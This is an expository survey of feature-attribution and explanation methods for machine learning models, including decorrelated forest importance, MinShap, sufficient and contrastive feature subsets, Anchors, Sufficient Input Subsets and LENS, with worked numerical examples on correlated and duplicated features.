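A model trained on correlated data may rely on the wrong features, and a faithful explanation will then report them. In *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025), Fröhlich, Durst and Behr give an example with five features. Only the first two affect the outcome, $Y = X_1 + X_2 + \text{noise}$. They have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and 0.8 with each of the three irrelevant features. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, rated the irrelevant features as more important than the two causes. Each irrelevant feature carries information about both causes, and its covariance with $Y$ is $0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6$, compared with $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$ for either cause.

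Their remedy changes how each tree chooses the feature on which to split the data. Before judging feature $j$, the algorithm gives every training row the weight

$$w = \frac{P(x_j)}{P(x_j \mid x_{-j})},$$

where $x_{-j}$ stands for the row's other values. Rows in which $x_j$ is unusual given the rest count for more, and in the weighted data feature $j$ is independent of the other features. The algorithm has to estimate these probabilities, which it does with a separate regression.

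Reweighting can also reveal effects that correlation hides. Take $f = 5X_1 - 3X_2$ with two binary features that agree 80% of the time and each equal 1 half the time. The average of $f$ is 1 whether $X_2$ is 0 or 1, because $X_2 = 1$ usually comes with $X_1 = 1$, which offsets the drop. In the weighted data the averages are 2.5 and −0.5, and their difference is the real effect of $X_2$, −3.

The main simulations used 100 features. In one design, $Y$ was again $X_1 + X_2$ plus noise. These two causes had a correlation of 0.4 with each other, and each had a correlation of 0.8 with an irrelevant feature, $X_3$. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when both causes rank above all other features.

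| Features | Training rows | Ordinary forest | Reweighted forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete | 500 | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| Discrete | 5,000 | 0.417 | 0.999 |
| Continuous | 500 | 0.417 | 0.547 |
| Continuous | 5,000 | 0.417 | 0.656 |

Ranking $X_3$ first and the two causes directly after it gives exactly 0.417, so the ordinary forest made the same mistake however much data it had. Both forests were almost equally accurate on test data from the same population.

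The method needs plenty of data because a few unusual rows can dominate the weighted sample. Fröhlich and colleagues therefore limited the weights so that the sample kept at least a quarter of its effective size, which left some correlation in place. The method has no effect when $B$ and $C$ are exact copies, because $P(C = 1 \mid B = 1)$ is 1, every row gets the same weight of 1/2, and no weighting can create rows in which $B$ and $C$ disagree. The scores in these tests measure how much each feature's splits reduce the forest's error overall, so they are not SHAP scores and do not explain single predictions.

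### MinShap: the smallest contribution instead of the average

Zheng and Raskutti replace the average in the Shapley formula with the minimum, as in their chain example. Here $v(S)$ measures how well the best model using only the features in $S$ can predict the outcome.

Write $\Delta_j(S) = v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)$ for what feature $j$ adds to a set $S$. The central assumption, called null monotonicity, is that a feature that adds nothing to some set also adds nothing to any larger set. Its contribution may otherwise rise or fall as the set grows. Under this assumption Zheng and Raskutti prove that

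$$\min_S \Delta_j(S) = 0 \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \Delta_j(N \setminus \{j\}) = 0,$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. The proof is short. If $j$ adds nothing to the set of all other features, the minimum is zero, because that set is one of those over which we minimise. If $j$ adds nothing to some smaller set, null monotonicity carries the zero up to the full set.

The right-hand side is what LOCO measures when it leaves one feature out, so with unlimited data MinShap would keep exactly the features that LOCO keeps. MinShap may do better with finite samples, where it requires a feature to pass many noisy comparisons rather than LOCO's one.

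The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw $K$ random orders of the features.
2. For each order, add the features one at a time, refit the model each time, and record how much the prediction error falls.
3. For each feature, take the smallest of its $K$ improvements.
4. Keep the feature if that improvement is at least $\sqrt{-2\ln(\alpha)\,\hat\sigma^2}$, where $\hat\sigma^2$ is its estimated variance and $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of keeping a redundant feature.

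For $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is about 2.4 standard errors. A redundant feature's true contribution is zero in any order that places it after all the features that matter. If $s$ features matter, this happens in at least one of every $s + 1$ orders on average. With $s = 8$, the probability that it happens at least once is at least 99.7% in fifty orders and at least 61% in eight.

More orders also give a useful feature more chances to fail a test. If the tests are independent and the feature has a 99% chance of passing each one, it has only about a 60% chance of passing all fifty. Zheng and Raskutti therefore offer variants that require a feature to pass most of the tests instead of all of them. Using many orders also takes considerable computation, since fifty orders of 20 features require 1,000 model fits, although some shortcuts avoid refitting.

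### How MinShap performed

The main simulations had 20 features, 3,000 rows and four kinds of relation between features and outcome, with correlations of up to 0.9. MinShap picked out the relevant features more accurately than LOCO, the lasso and GCM. GCM is a test that predicts both a feature and the outcome from the other features and checks whether the errors are correlated. MinShap was also more consistent than LOCO. When each method was run on two datasets simulated from the same design, the features selected in both made up on average 98%, 78%, 91% and 98% of those selected in either for MinShap, depending on the design, compared with 71%, 74%, 71% and 67% for LOCO.

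Repeating LOCO on many random halves of the data, and keeping only the features it selected at least 80% of the time, brought it about level with MinShap in three of the four designs, though it took much longer. Much of MinShap's advantage over LOCO may therefore come from repeating the test rather than from taking the minimum. LOCO and GCM did better than MinShap with small samples, and MinShap's relative performance also dropped when a large share of the features mattered.

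On real data nobody knows which features are redundant, so Zheng and Raskutti compared the prediction errors of models trained on the selected features. The table gives the mean squared error on held-out data and, in brackets, the number of features typically selected.

| Data | Model | MinShap | LOCO | GCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | XGBoost | 0.4045 (4) | 0.4027 (4) | 0.4039 (6) |
| | Random forest | 0.4288 (3) | 0.4285 (3) | 0.4244 (8) |
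| California house prices | XGBoost | 0.3281 (4) | 0.3262 (7) | 0.3257 (7) |
| | Random forest | 0.3456 (3) | 0.3204 (7) | 0.3162 (7) |
| Diabetes progression | XGBoost | 3,455 (2) | 3,311 (4) | 3,228 (4) |
| | Random forest | 3,708 (2) | 3,438 (2) | 3,294 (6) |

MinShap had the highest error in all six comparisons. The differences for wine were too small to matter, but for house prices with a random forest its error was 9% above GCM's. MinShap chose features more consistently than LOCO in all six comparisons, and usually kept fewer than GCM. It therefore suits an analyst who wants a short, repeatable list more than one who wants the best predictions.

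### Does null monotonicity hold?

Zheng and Raskutti argue that null monotonicity follows from two conditions on the causal diagram. The first is that the outcome does not influence any feature. The second, called faithfulness, is that variables are independent only where the diagram implies it, so effects never cancel by accident. Faithfulness excludes cases like the two coins and whether they match, where MinShap would drop both coins because neither adds anything on its own.

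The two conditions are not enough, however. Consider the diagram

$$X_1 \to X_3 \leftarrow X_2 \to Y.$$

$X_1$ by itself is unrelated to $Y$. But once we know $X_3$, we can use $X_1$ to infer how much of $X_3$ came from $X_2$, which influences $Y$. The published proof covers only the case in which knowing a new feature links $X_1$ to $Y$ because both influence that feature directly, whereas here the link is through $X_2$.

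For a numerical example, let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent normal variables with variance 1, let $X_3 = X_1 + X_2$ plus noise of variance 1, and let $Y$ be $X_2$ plus noise. Of the variance in $Y$ that $X_2$ explains, $X_1$ alone explains none, $X_3$ alone explains 1/3, and the two together explain 1/2. $X_1$ therefore adds 0 to the empty set but 1/6 to $\{X_3\}$, which contradicts null monotonicity.

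The selection is still correct in this example. $X_1$ and $X_3$ each add nothing once $X_2$ is known, so both have a minimum of zero and MinShap drops them. $X_2$ adds at least 1/2 in every order, so MinShap keeps it.

This holds for any diagram that meets the two conditions, as long as the data include all its variables and the measure of prediction error responds to every kind of dependence. Under faithfulness, a direct cause of $Y$ remains informative whatever else we know, so its contribution is never zero. Any other feature adds nothing once we know all the direct causes, because $Y$ influences none of the features. The minimum is therefore zero exactly for the redundant features, so the theorem's conclusion holds without null monotonicity.

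MinShap can drop a useful feature when a relevant cause is missing from the data, and few real datasets record every relevant cause. Without $X_2$, for example, $X_1$ adds 0 by itself and 1/6 after $X_3$, so its minimum is zero even though it is useful. MinShap therefore keeps only $X_3$, which explains 1/3, while $X_1$ and $X_3$ together could explain 1/2.

The condition that the outcome influences no feature is also more restrictive than it looks. Zheng and Raskutti call it standard in machine learning because a model computes the outcome from the features. In reality, outcomes often influence features, as when a disease changes a blood test result. In Martin and Haufe's glucose example, MinShap would discard breakfast, which is informative only alongside the glucose reading.

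### Exact copies

On the lending data, MinShap has a different problem, which is that it drops too much. Here the outcome is the bank's decision, and the value of a feature set is the amount of the decision's variance it explains. The full set explains 3/16. Income adds 1/16 on its own and 1/8 after credit history, so its minimum is 1/16 and MinShap keeps it. MinShap drops both $B$ and $C$, for the same reason that LOCO gives them zero. That leaves only income, which explains a third of what the full set explains.

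Null monotonicity holds in this case, and the theorem is correct, because each copy is redundant given the other features. But it doesn't follow that an analyst can remove both copies at once. Zheng and Raskutti note that their feature-by-feature criterion finds the smallest set that predicts as well as all the features only under standard assumptions that make this set unique. Here there are two smallest sets, $\{A, B\}$ and $\{A, C\}$.

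Near-copies cause similar trouble. In a linear model, two features with a correlation of 0.99 each retain only about 2% of the contribution they would make if independent, which may be indistinguishable from zero in a small sample. An analyst can avoid losing both by removing one feature at a time and testing again after each removal. Once the analyst removes either $B$ or $C$, the other is no longer redundant and stays, so the result depends on which one is removed first.

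## What makes a subset of features sufficient and minimal

An explanation can name a few features instead of scoring every one. For the approved loan applicant, it might be "income is high and the credit history is clean". This implies that the prediction stays the same as long as these features keep their values, which we can check.

### Sufficient, minimal and contrastive subsets

Write $(x_S, z_{\bar S})$ for an input that takes its values from $x$ on the features in $S$ and from $z$ on all the others. A set $S$ is a sufficient subset for the prediction $f(x)$ if

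$$f(x_S, z_{\bar S}) = f(x) \quad\text{for every input } z.$$

The set of all features always passes this test, so a useful explanation must also be short. A sufficient subset is minimal if no smaller set inside it is sufficient. A smallest subset has the fewest features of all sufficient subsets. For models that output a number, *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) requires only that the output stay within a chosen distance of $f(x)$.

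*On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) describes a decision tree that recognises *Cattleya* orchids from four yes-or-no features: fragrant flowers, one or two leaves, large flowers, and sympodial growth (new shoots branch off sideways). For a plant with all four, the tree checks every feature before classifying it, but two smaller subsets are each sufficient and minimal: {fragrant, sympodial} and {leaves, large flowers, sympodial}. Only the first is a smallest sufficient subset.

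A contrastive subset answers the opposite question, namely which features could change the prediction while the rest stay fixed. A set $C$ is contrastive if

$$f(z_C, x_{\bar C}) \neq f(x) \quad\text{for some input } z.$$

Researchers usually also require that no smaller subset of $C$ has this property. The orchid has three such subsets: {sympodial}, {fragrant, leaves} and {fragrant, large flowers}.

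A set of features is sufficient exactly when it shares at least one feature with every contrastive subset. If it shared none with some contrastive subset, the features in that subset could all vary and change the prediction. Conversely, if a set is not sufficient, some change to the features outside it alters the prediction, so those features include a contrastive subset. The minimal sufficient subsets are therefore the sets that share a feature with every contrastive subset but would no longer do so if any feature were removed. The same rule gives the contrastive subsets from the minimal sufficient ones. In the orchid example, a sufficient subset must contain sympodial growth and either fragrance, which is in both remaining contrastive subsets, or both leaves and large flowers. Létoffé and colleagues trace this relation to Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems.

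Different papers call a minimal subset an "abductive explanation", a "prime implicant explanation" or a "sufficient reason". Audemard and colleagues reserve "minimal sufficient reason" for a sufficient subset with the fewest features. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, call contrastive subsets "necessary reasons".

A contrastive subset shows that some change to its features would alter the prediction, but not that every change would. If {income} is contrastive for a rejected applicant, a higher income might lead to approval, but a lower one probably wouldn't. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) therefore proposes a stronger explanation that states the new values and which features must stay as they are. Suppose a model returns 1 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1 or if $x_3$ is 1, so it returns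 0 for the input $(1,0,0)$. Setting $x_2$ to 1 guarantees an output of 1 as long as $x_1$ keeps its value. Setting $x_3$ to 1 guarantees it whatever the values of the other two features.

### Which inputs to allow

The words "for every input" raise the problem of missing features again. In the lending data, $C$ is a copy of $B$, so inputs where they differ never occur. If the definition covers those inputs, $\{A, B\}$ is the only minimal subset for the model $A \cdot B$. $\{A, C\}$ is not sufficient because the model would reject the impossible applicant $(1,0,1)$. If the definition covers only inputs with $B = C$, $\{A, C\}$ is also a minimal subset. The table gives the approved applicant's minimal subsets for four formulas that give the same output for every possible applicant.

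| Formula | All inputs allowed | Only inputs with $B = C$ |
|---|---|---|
| $A \cdot B$ | $\{A,B\}$ | $\{A,B\}$, $\{A,C\}$ |
| $A \cdot C$ | $\{A,C\}$ | $\{A,B\}$, $\{A,C\}$ |
| $A \cdot (B + C)/2$ | $\{A,B,C\}$ | $\{A,B\}$, $\{A,C\}$ |
| $A \cdot B \cdot C$ | $\{A,B,C\}$ | $\{A,B\}$, $\{A,C\}$ |

As with the marginal and conditional rules, the explanation either depends on the model's outputs for applicants who could not exist or can include a column that the formula does not use.

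Most work on explanations with logical guarantees assumes that all inputs are possible, according to the survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022). In *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021), Gorji and Rubin argue for excluding impossible inputs, partly because this never lengthens the shortest explanation and sometimes shortens it. For $A \cdot B \cdot C$, excluding them shortens the explanation from three features to two.

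Contrastive subsets get longer instead. For $A \cdot B$, they are $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ if all inputs are allowed. If $B$ must equal $C$, they are $\{A\}$ and $\{B, C\}$, because $B$ and $C$ can only change together. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) finds the same pattern in experiments and argues that the longer contrastive subsets are far more useful because they do not rely on impossible inputs.

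Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, call an explanation "superfluous" if it holds only because an unused feature implies a used one. They remove these by comparing the possible inputs each explanation covers. Suppose a model returns 1 for anyone who is a woman or pregnant. For a pregnant woman, {woman} and {pregnant} are both minimal subsets. Every pregnant person in the example is a woman, so {woman} covers everyone {pregnant} covers, as well as women who aren't pregnant. The method therefore keeps only {woman}.

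This does not help with exact copies. $\{A, B\}$ and $\{A, C\}$ cover the same applicants, so Cooper and Amgoud treat them as equivalent and keep only one. For the model $A \cdot B$, they could keep $\{A, C\}$, which includes a column the formula does not use.

Preferring wide coverage can also mean a longer explanation. Gorji and Rubin trained a decision tree on 6,945 patients with head injuries to predict who would recover well. For one patient, they found two non-equivalent explanations. The shorter one had three conditions, including that the patient was in the first of seven age groups. The other replaced that condition with "not in the sixth group" and "not in the seventh group", so it had four conditions, but it covered more patients.

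Excluding impossible inputs can greatly increase the number of minimal subsets. In an example based on one by Cooper and Amgoud, a model has 21 yes-or-no features and returns the value of the last one. In every possible input, the last feature is 1 exactly when at least ten of the other twenty are 1. If impossible inputs are included, the only minimal subset for an input of all ones is the last feature. If they are excluded, any ten of the other features also suffice, which adds 184,756 minimal subsets. The coverage rule removes all the added subsets.

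The increase can also come from restrictions on the inputs rather than from the model. Gorji and Rubin trained a decision tree to recognise noughts-and-crosses boards on which X has won, and explained its answer for a board where X had filled the top row. There were 8 minimal subsets with no restriction on inputs, 11 when no cell could hold both an X and an O, and 46 when the board had to result from legal play. One of the 46 contains no X, only an O in one corner and three empty cells, which under the rules is enough to guarantee the answer.

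A narrower option is to check only the inputs in a dataset. This is much faster, but a subset may then pass only because the dataset contains no counterexample. Cooper and Amgoud give the example of a classifier of mammals. A dataset might support "it is a mammal because it feeds its young milk" for a mouse, and "it is not a mammal because it lays eggs" for an eagle. A platypus does both, so the two explanations cannot both be right.

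### Preserving the prediction with high probability

A single unusual input can make a subset insufficient, so sufficient subsets can be too large to be useful. A δ-sufficient subset only has to preserve the prediction with probability at least $\delta$:

$$\Pr\bigl[f(x_S, Z_{\bar S}) = f(x)\bigr] \geq \delta,$$

where $Z_{\bar S}$ stands for random values of the other features. The distribution of these values matters here too. In *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022), every combination of the free features is equally likely. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, instead draw them conditionally on the fixed ones. For the model $A \cdot B$, fixing $A$ and $C$ preserves the approval with probability 1/2 under the first rule and 1 under the second.

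Fixing more features can never make a sufficient subset insufficient, because fewer inputs remain to check, but it can make a subset lose δ-sufficiency. Suppose a model returns 1 if $x_1$ or $x_2$ is 1, both features are independent fair coin tosses, and the input is $(1, 0)$. The model returns 1 with probability 3/4 when no features are fixed, but with probability 1/2 when $x_2$ is fixed at 0, because then only $x_1$ can produce a 1. The empty set is therefore 0.7-sufficient, while $\{x_2\}$ is not.

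In this example the empty set qualifies because the model returns 1 for most inputs. The user learns nothing about this input from an explanation with no features, so $\delta$ has to be higher than the share of inputs that get the same answer.

The drop in probability also affects the search for minimal subsets. An obvious method starts with all the features and removes them one at a time while the set stays sufficient. This works for strict sufficiency, but Arenas and colleagues show that it can fail for δ-sufficiency. One example is a model that returns 0 if exactly two of its three features are 1 and returns 1 otherwise, with the input $(1,1,1)$ and all combinations of feature values equally likely.

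| Features fixed at 1 | Probability that the output stays 1 |
|---|---|
| All three | 1 |
| Any two | 1/2 |
| Any one | 1/2 |
| None | 5/8 |

With $\delta = 0.6$, removing any one feature from the full set brings the probability below the threshold, so the method stops and returns all three features. That set is not minimal, because the empty set is also sufficient.

The problem disappears if we average over all predictions instead of explaining one. Bassan and colleagues prove that the average probability of preserving the output never falls when we fix another feature. In the example with $x_1$ or $x_2$, fixing $x_2$ raises this average from 0.625 to 0.75. But a subset chosen this way describes the model as a whole and may explain a particular prediction poorly.

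### Film and beer reviews

In *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020) compare minimal subsets with Shapley values on models whose rules they wrote. One model scores a film review 0.9 if it contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0.

The model gives 0.7 to the review "The movie was good, it was actually nice." To compute the Shapley values, we delete words and record the model's output. "Nice" adds 0.7 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes after "good", for an average of 0.4. "Good" adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0 if it comes after "nice", for an average of 0.3. The minimal subset is {"nice"}, because that word alone gives 0.7.

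Camburu and colleagues regard both explanations as correct. "Good" was not needed for this score, but the model would have relied on it if "nice" had been missing. The Shapley values alone don't show that "good" was redundant. A model that returned 0.7 for both words together, 0.1 for "nice" alone and 0 for "good" alone would also produce Shapley values of 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good", although it needs both words to reach 0.7.

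The difference is larger for "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", which gets a score of 0.9. The minimal subset is {"very", "good"}. The Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very", so "nice", which is outside the subset, has about three times the value of "very", which is in it.

These subsets depend on deleting words rather than replacing them. If the other words could be anything, {"nice"} would not be sufficient in the first review, because changing them to "very good" would raise the score to 0.9.

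Other examples by Camburu and colleagues show that both types of explanation can mislead. Their beer-review models search for words about taste, smell and appearance, and link each opinion word to the nearest of these.

- **Reasons that cancel out.** One model adds up its scores for the three aspects. For "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste", it adds 1, 0.6 and −0.6 and returns 1. The minimal subset is {"amazing", "appearance"}, because the other two aspects cancel out. A reader would not learn that the model had counted a complaint about the taste. The Shapley values include all three aspects, but give "smell" 0.15, "appearance" 0.12 and "taste" only 0.03, although the model treats the aspects equally.
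- **Scores distorted by deletion.** A second model scores only the smell. For "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", it returns −0.3, and {"peculiar", "smell"} explains this well. But deleting "Tastes" links "horrible" to the smell. As a result, "Tastes" gets a Shapley value of 0.26, twice the size of the −0.13 for "peculiar".
- **Subsets distorted by deletion.** A third model scores only the taste. For "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", there are two minimal subsets, each with "Tastes" and one of the two uses of "amazing". The second use really describes the smell and becomes linked to the taste only when the word "smell" is deleted. The Shapley values reflect the difference better, with 0.42 for the first "amazing" and 0.08 for the second.

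Camburu and colleagues suggest showing both types of explanation together. In the first film review, a reader could then see that "nice" was enough and that "good" would have mattered if "nice" were absent. The examples prove that these faults can occur but don't show how often they do in trained models.

### Many minimal subsets for one prediction

A prediction can have several minimal subsets because there can be more than one way to include at least one feature from every contrastive subset. If the contrastive subsets are ten separate pairs of features, a minimal subset contains one feature from each pair, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ minimal subsets. Audemard and colleagues found a handwritten digit for which a decision tree's prediction had 482,185,073,664 minimal subsets. The two they show differ in many pixels.

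In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) looked for multiple sufficient subsets in the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They divided each image into 49 patches and blurred or blacked out all but a few. A set of patches counted as sufficient if it preserved at least 90% of a neural network's original confidence. For about 80% of the images, ten patches or fewer were enough.

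The broadest search found an average of 1.87 sets per image when no two sets could share a patch, and 4.51 when they could share one. With no sharing allowed, it found only one set for 79% of the images. The search did not try every combination, so images may have more sets than it found. Passing this test also does not guarantee what the network would do if the hidden patches showed something else.

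Showing only one minimal subset can hide what an auditor is looking for. If $B$ is a sensitive attribute and $C$ looks harmless, an auditor who sees only $\{A, C\}$ has no reason to suspect that the model uses $B$. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) likewise argues that a single explanation severely limits insight into a classifier, and that several explanations help to detect errors.

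Some evidence suggests that seeing more than one subset helps people predict a model's behaviour. Shitole and colleagues drew graphs that show several sufficient sets for an image and how the network's confidence falls as patches are removed. They asked 100 participants which of two partly covered versions of an image the network would score higher. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that on such a task the graphs raised accuracy from an average of 57% to 86%, while heatmaps, which colour an image by importance, did not help. The extra subsets may not account for the whole gain, because the graphs also contain information about covered images, the subject of the questions. Shitole and colleagues found that the full graphs worked better than the sufficient sets alone.

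When there are too many subsets to show, a summary can list the features that appear in all of them and those that appear in at least one. Audemard and colleagues call these necessary and relevant features, and prove that both can be found efficiently for a decision tree. They also count how many subsets each feature appears in, which again gives each feature a score.

A feature is necessary, meaning it is in every minimal subset, exactly when it is a contrastive subset by itself. It is relevant, meaning it is in at least one minimal subset, exactly when it is in at least one contrastive subset. In the orchid example, all four features are relevant but only sympodial growth is necessary. In the lending data with $B = C$, income is necessary, while $B$ and $C$ are only relevant. Someone who looked only at the necessary features would miss the credit history, just as they would with leave-one-out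 scores.

### Combining sufficiency with necessity

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) searches for a subset that preserves the prediction when we keep it and removes the basis for the prediction when we take it away. Let $v(S)$ be the average output when only the features in $S$ are known. The method measures two gaps:

$$\Delta_{\text{suf}}(S) = |f(x) - v(S)|, \qquad \Delta_{\text{nec}}(S) = |v(\bar S) - v(\emptyset)|.$$

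The first gap is small if knowing $S$ is almost as good as knowing everything. The second is small if the features outside $S$ are almost as uninformative as knowing nothing. The method then chooses the subset, up to some maximum size, that minimises

$$\alpha\,\Delta_{\text{suf}}(S) + (1 - \alpha)\,\Delta_{\text{nec}}(S),$$

where $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much sufficiency counts. If the minimum is $\varepsilon$, the two gaps are at most $\varepsilon/\alpha$ and $\varepsilon/(1-\alpha)$.

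These definitions concern average outputs, so they are weaker than a guarantee for every input. If a model's output for $x$ equals its overall average, even the empty set has no sufficiency gap. Necessity also means something different here than in Audemard and colleagues' list, because it applies to a whole set.

The gaps for the approved loan applicant, with the model $A \cdot B$, show how the method treats a duplicate column.

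| Subset | Sufficiency gap, marginal | Necessity gap, marginal | Sufficiency gap, conditional | Necessity gap, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{A, B\}$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| $\{A, C\}$ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| $\{A, B, C\}$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the marginal rule, $\{A, B\}$ closes both gaps. Under the conditional rule, $\{A, B\}$ and $\{A, C\}$ are sufficient but not necessary, because the copy left out still reveals the credit history, so only the full set closes both gaps. Combining the two criteria can therefore show readers that a second column carries the same information, but it makes the explanation longer.

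A subset $S$ with a small combined gap is also guaranteed a high Shapley value as a group. If we treat $S$ and the remaining features as two players, and measure each set's value by how close its $v$ comes to the prediction, the Shapley value of $S$ is at least $|f(x) - v(\emptyset)|$ minus the combined gap with $\alpha = 1/2$.

In one experiment, the researchers explained a network that detects bleeding in CT scans of the brain. On scans with several areas of bleeding, the sufficient subsets covered one or two areas but never all of them, while the necessary subsets covered at least part of every area. Existing methods, including Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP, found sufficient subsets but not necessary ones. The comparison used only 20 scans, and the new method had an advantage because it directly optimised the gaps used to measure success. "Uninformative" also has an odd meaning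 here, because the network's output for the average scan, which served as the baseline, was about 0.64. The output therefore still indicated bleeding when a necessary subset was hidden.

A second experiment used a network that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. The sufficient subset was the mouth. When a generative model replaced only the mouth, the new faces still smiled, because the rest of the face showed signs of a smile. The necessary subset also included the dimples and eyes, and when the generative model replaced all of these, half of the new faces had no smile.

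## Finding subsets by sampling or by training a selector

Proving that even one subset is sufficient can require checking every combination of values of the remaining features. Several methods skip this proof and test a subset on a sample of inputs, on one input with the other features masked, or with a second model trained for the purpose. Their results therefore depend on how they fill in missing features, as LIME and SHAP scores do.

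### Anchors: growing a rule

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, replaced LIME's linear function with a rule, such as "if a review contains 'not' and 'bad', the model calls it positive". The user supplies the model, the input $x$, a way of generating variants of $x$, and a required precision $\tau$. Each condition in a rule $R$ ties one feature to its value in $x$. The precision of the rule is

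$$\text{prec}(R) = \Pr\bigl[f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ satisfies } R\bigr],$$

so a rule that reaches $\tau$ is a δ-sufficient subset with $\delta = \tau$. The coverage of a rule is the share of all variants that satisfy it. The search works as follows:

1. Start with the empty rule, which every variant satisfies.
2. Extend each current rule by one condition in every possible way. Drop extensions that cover no more than the best rule found so far, since further conditions can only reduce coverage.
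3. Estimate the precision of the extensions by sampling, and keep the ten best.
4. If any of the ten reaches $\tau$, remember the one with the widest coverage.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no extensions remain, then return the remembered rule.

Step 3 uses a bandit algorithm, a method for finding the best of several options with few trials. To find the single most precise rule, it keeps a confidence interval for each candidate's precision. It samples only from the rule with the highest estimated precision and whichever other rule has the highest upper limit, until the second could be more precise than the first by at most a small tolerance. The version that keeps ten rules works similarly. In step 4, a rule passes only if the lower limit of its interval is above $\tau$. Ribeiro and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.95 and accepted a 5% risk of error. Each explanation took between a few seconds and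 a few minutes.

Growing rules one condition at a time works badly when features matter only in combination. If a model checks whether two coins match, fixing one coin leaves the precision at 1/2, the same as fixing an irrelevant feature. Keeping ten candidate rules instead of one makes the search less likely to discard both coins at the start.

Anchors generates variants differently for each type of data. In a text, it replaces the free words with random words of the same part of speech, favouring those similar to the originals. In an image, it pastes another photograph over the free parts. One network still recognised a beagle with over 90% confidence when an underwater scene covered everything except pieces of the dog.

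Anchors is formally defined with a conditional distribution, but for tables its procedure fixes the features in the rule and takes all the others from one row of real data. KernelSHAP uses the same marginal rule, so the copied column has the same effect as when all inputs are allowed. For the approved applicant, Anchors returns $\{A, B\}$ if the model is $A \cdot B$, but all three features if it is $A \cdot B \cdot C$.

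Overlapping features can make real rules longer too. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a model's prediction, made with a probability of only 0.57, that a man earned over $50,000. The rule used nine of his twelve features, including that he was a husband, married and male. "Husband" implies the other two, but overwriting one column at a time can produce a female husband, whom the model may treat differently.

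Anchors also has to divide continuous features into ranges. The Alan Turing Institute notes that the thresholds can be arbitrary and that the search may find no rule if the required precision is too strict. A rule that matches $x$ exactly always meets that precision, but a rule made of ranges may mention every feature and still cover inputs with other predictions.

### Sufficient Input Subsets: masking backwards

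Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, started from the full input and removed features. Their method, Sufficient Input Subsets, takes a model, an input and a threshold $\tau$ that the model's output exceeds, such as a 0.9 probability of a positive review. To mask a feature, it substitutes the feature's average value. The method has three steps:

1. Mask the feature whose loss lowers the output least, then the next, and so on until every feature is masked. Record the order.
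2. Start again from the fully masked input and restore features in reverse order, beginning with the last one masked, until the output reaches $\tau$. The restored features form the first subset.
3. Set that subset aside, keep it masked, and repeat on the remaining features until they can no longer reach $\tau$ together.

The method returns a list of subsets that share no features. Masking all of them brings the model's output below $\tau$. In one beer review, the method found three separate groups of words that each supported a positive rating for aroma.

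Step 1 continues after the output first drops below $\tau$ because the output may rise again later. Carter and colleagues proved that no single feature can be dropped from a returned subset, but a smaller subset not tested during the search may suffice. One pass over 100 features takes 5,050 model evaluations, though many of them can run in parallel. If the fully masked input already reaches $\tau$, the method returns nothing.

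This is a much weaker test than sufficiency for every input, because it checks each subset with only one set of replacement values. Those values may also be impossible together. Carter and colleagues found that average values and random draws changed the output by roughly the same amount, while zeros affected predictions more.

Duplicate columns can make the method return the same reason twice or omit one. Suppose a bank approves anyone with a clean history in either copy, $B$ or $C$, so $f = \max(B, C)$. With a threshold of 0.9 and masks of 1/2, the method returns $\{B\}$ and $\{C\}$, which look like separate evidence but are the same record. If the bank also requires a high income, so that $f = A \cdot \max(B, C)$, both $\{A, B\}$ and $\{A, C\}$ reach the threshold. The method can return only one of them, because both contain $A$ and the subsets may not overlap.

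### LENS: checking every subset

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, checked every candidate subset to avoid the risks of a step-by-step search. Their method, LENS, takes a model, a threshold $\tau$, a list of candidate subsets, an order of preference among them, and a "context", which is a distribution of inputs to test them on. The order usually favors subsets with fewer features, but a user could also rank changes by cost.

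LENS draws a sample from the context and goes through the candidates from most to least preferred. It skips any candidate that contains a subset it has already accepted. For each of the others, it takes the sampled inputs that have those feature values, calculates the share with the outcome, and accepts the candidate if this share is at least $\tau$. If the sample is only part of the population, LENS uses a statistical test to decide whether the true share exceeds $\tau$. It outputs the accepted subsets and a necessity score, which is the share of all cases with the outcome that at least one accepted subset covers. A higher $\tau$ gives more reliable subsets but usually lowers the necessity score.

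In a longer version of the paper, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2022) illustrate necessity with 100 imaginary loan applicants. Of the 15 whom the bank approved, 5 had a degree, so a degree has a necessity of 1/3. A common alternative is the share of applicants without a degree who were rejected, which here is 40 out of 50, or 80%. That figure makes a degree look essential, although most of the approved applicants had none.

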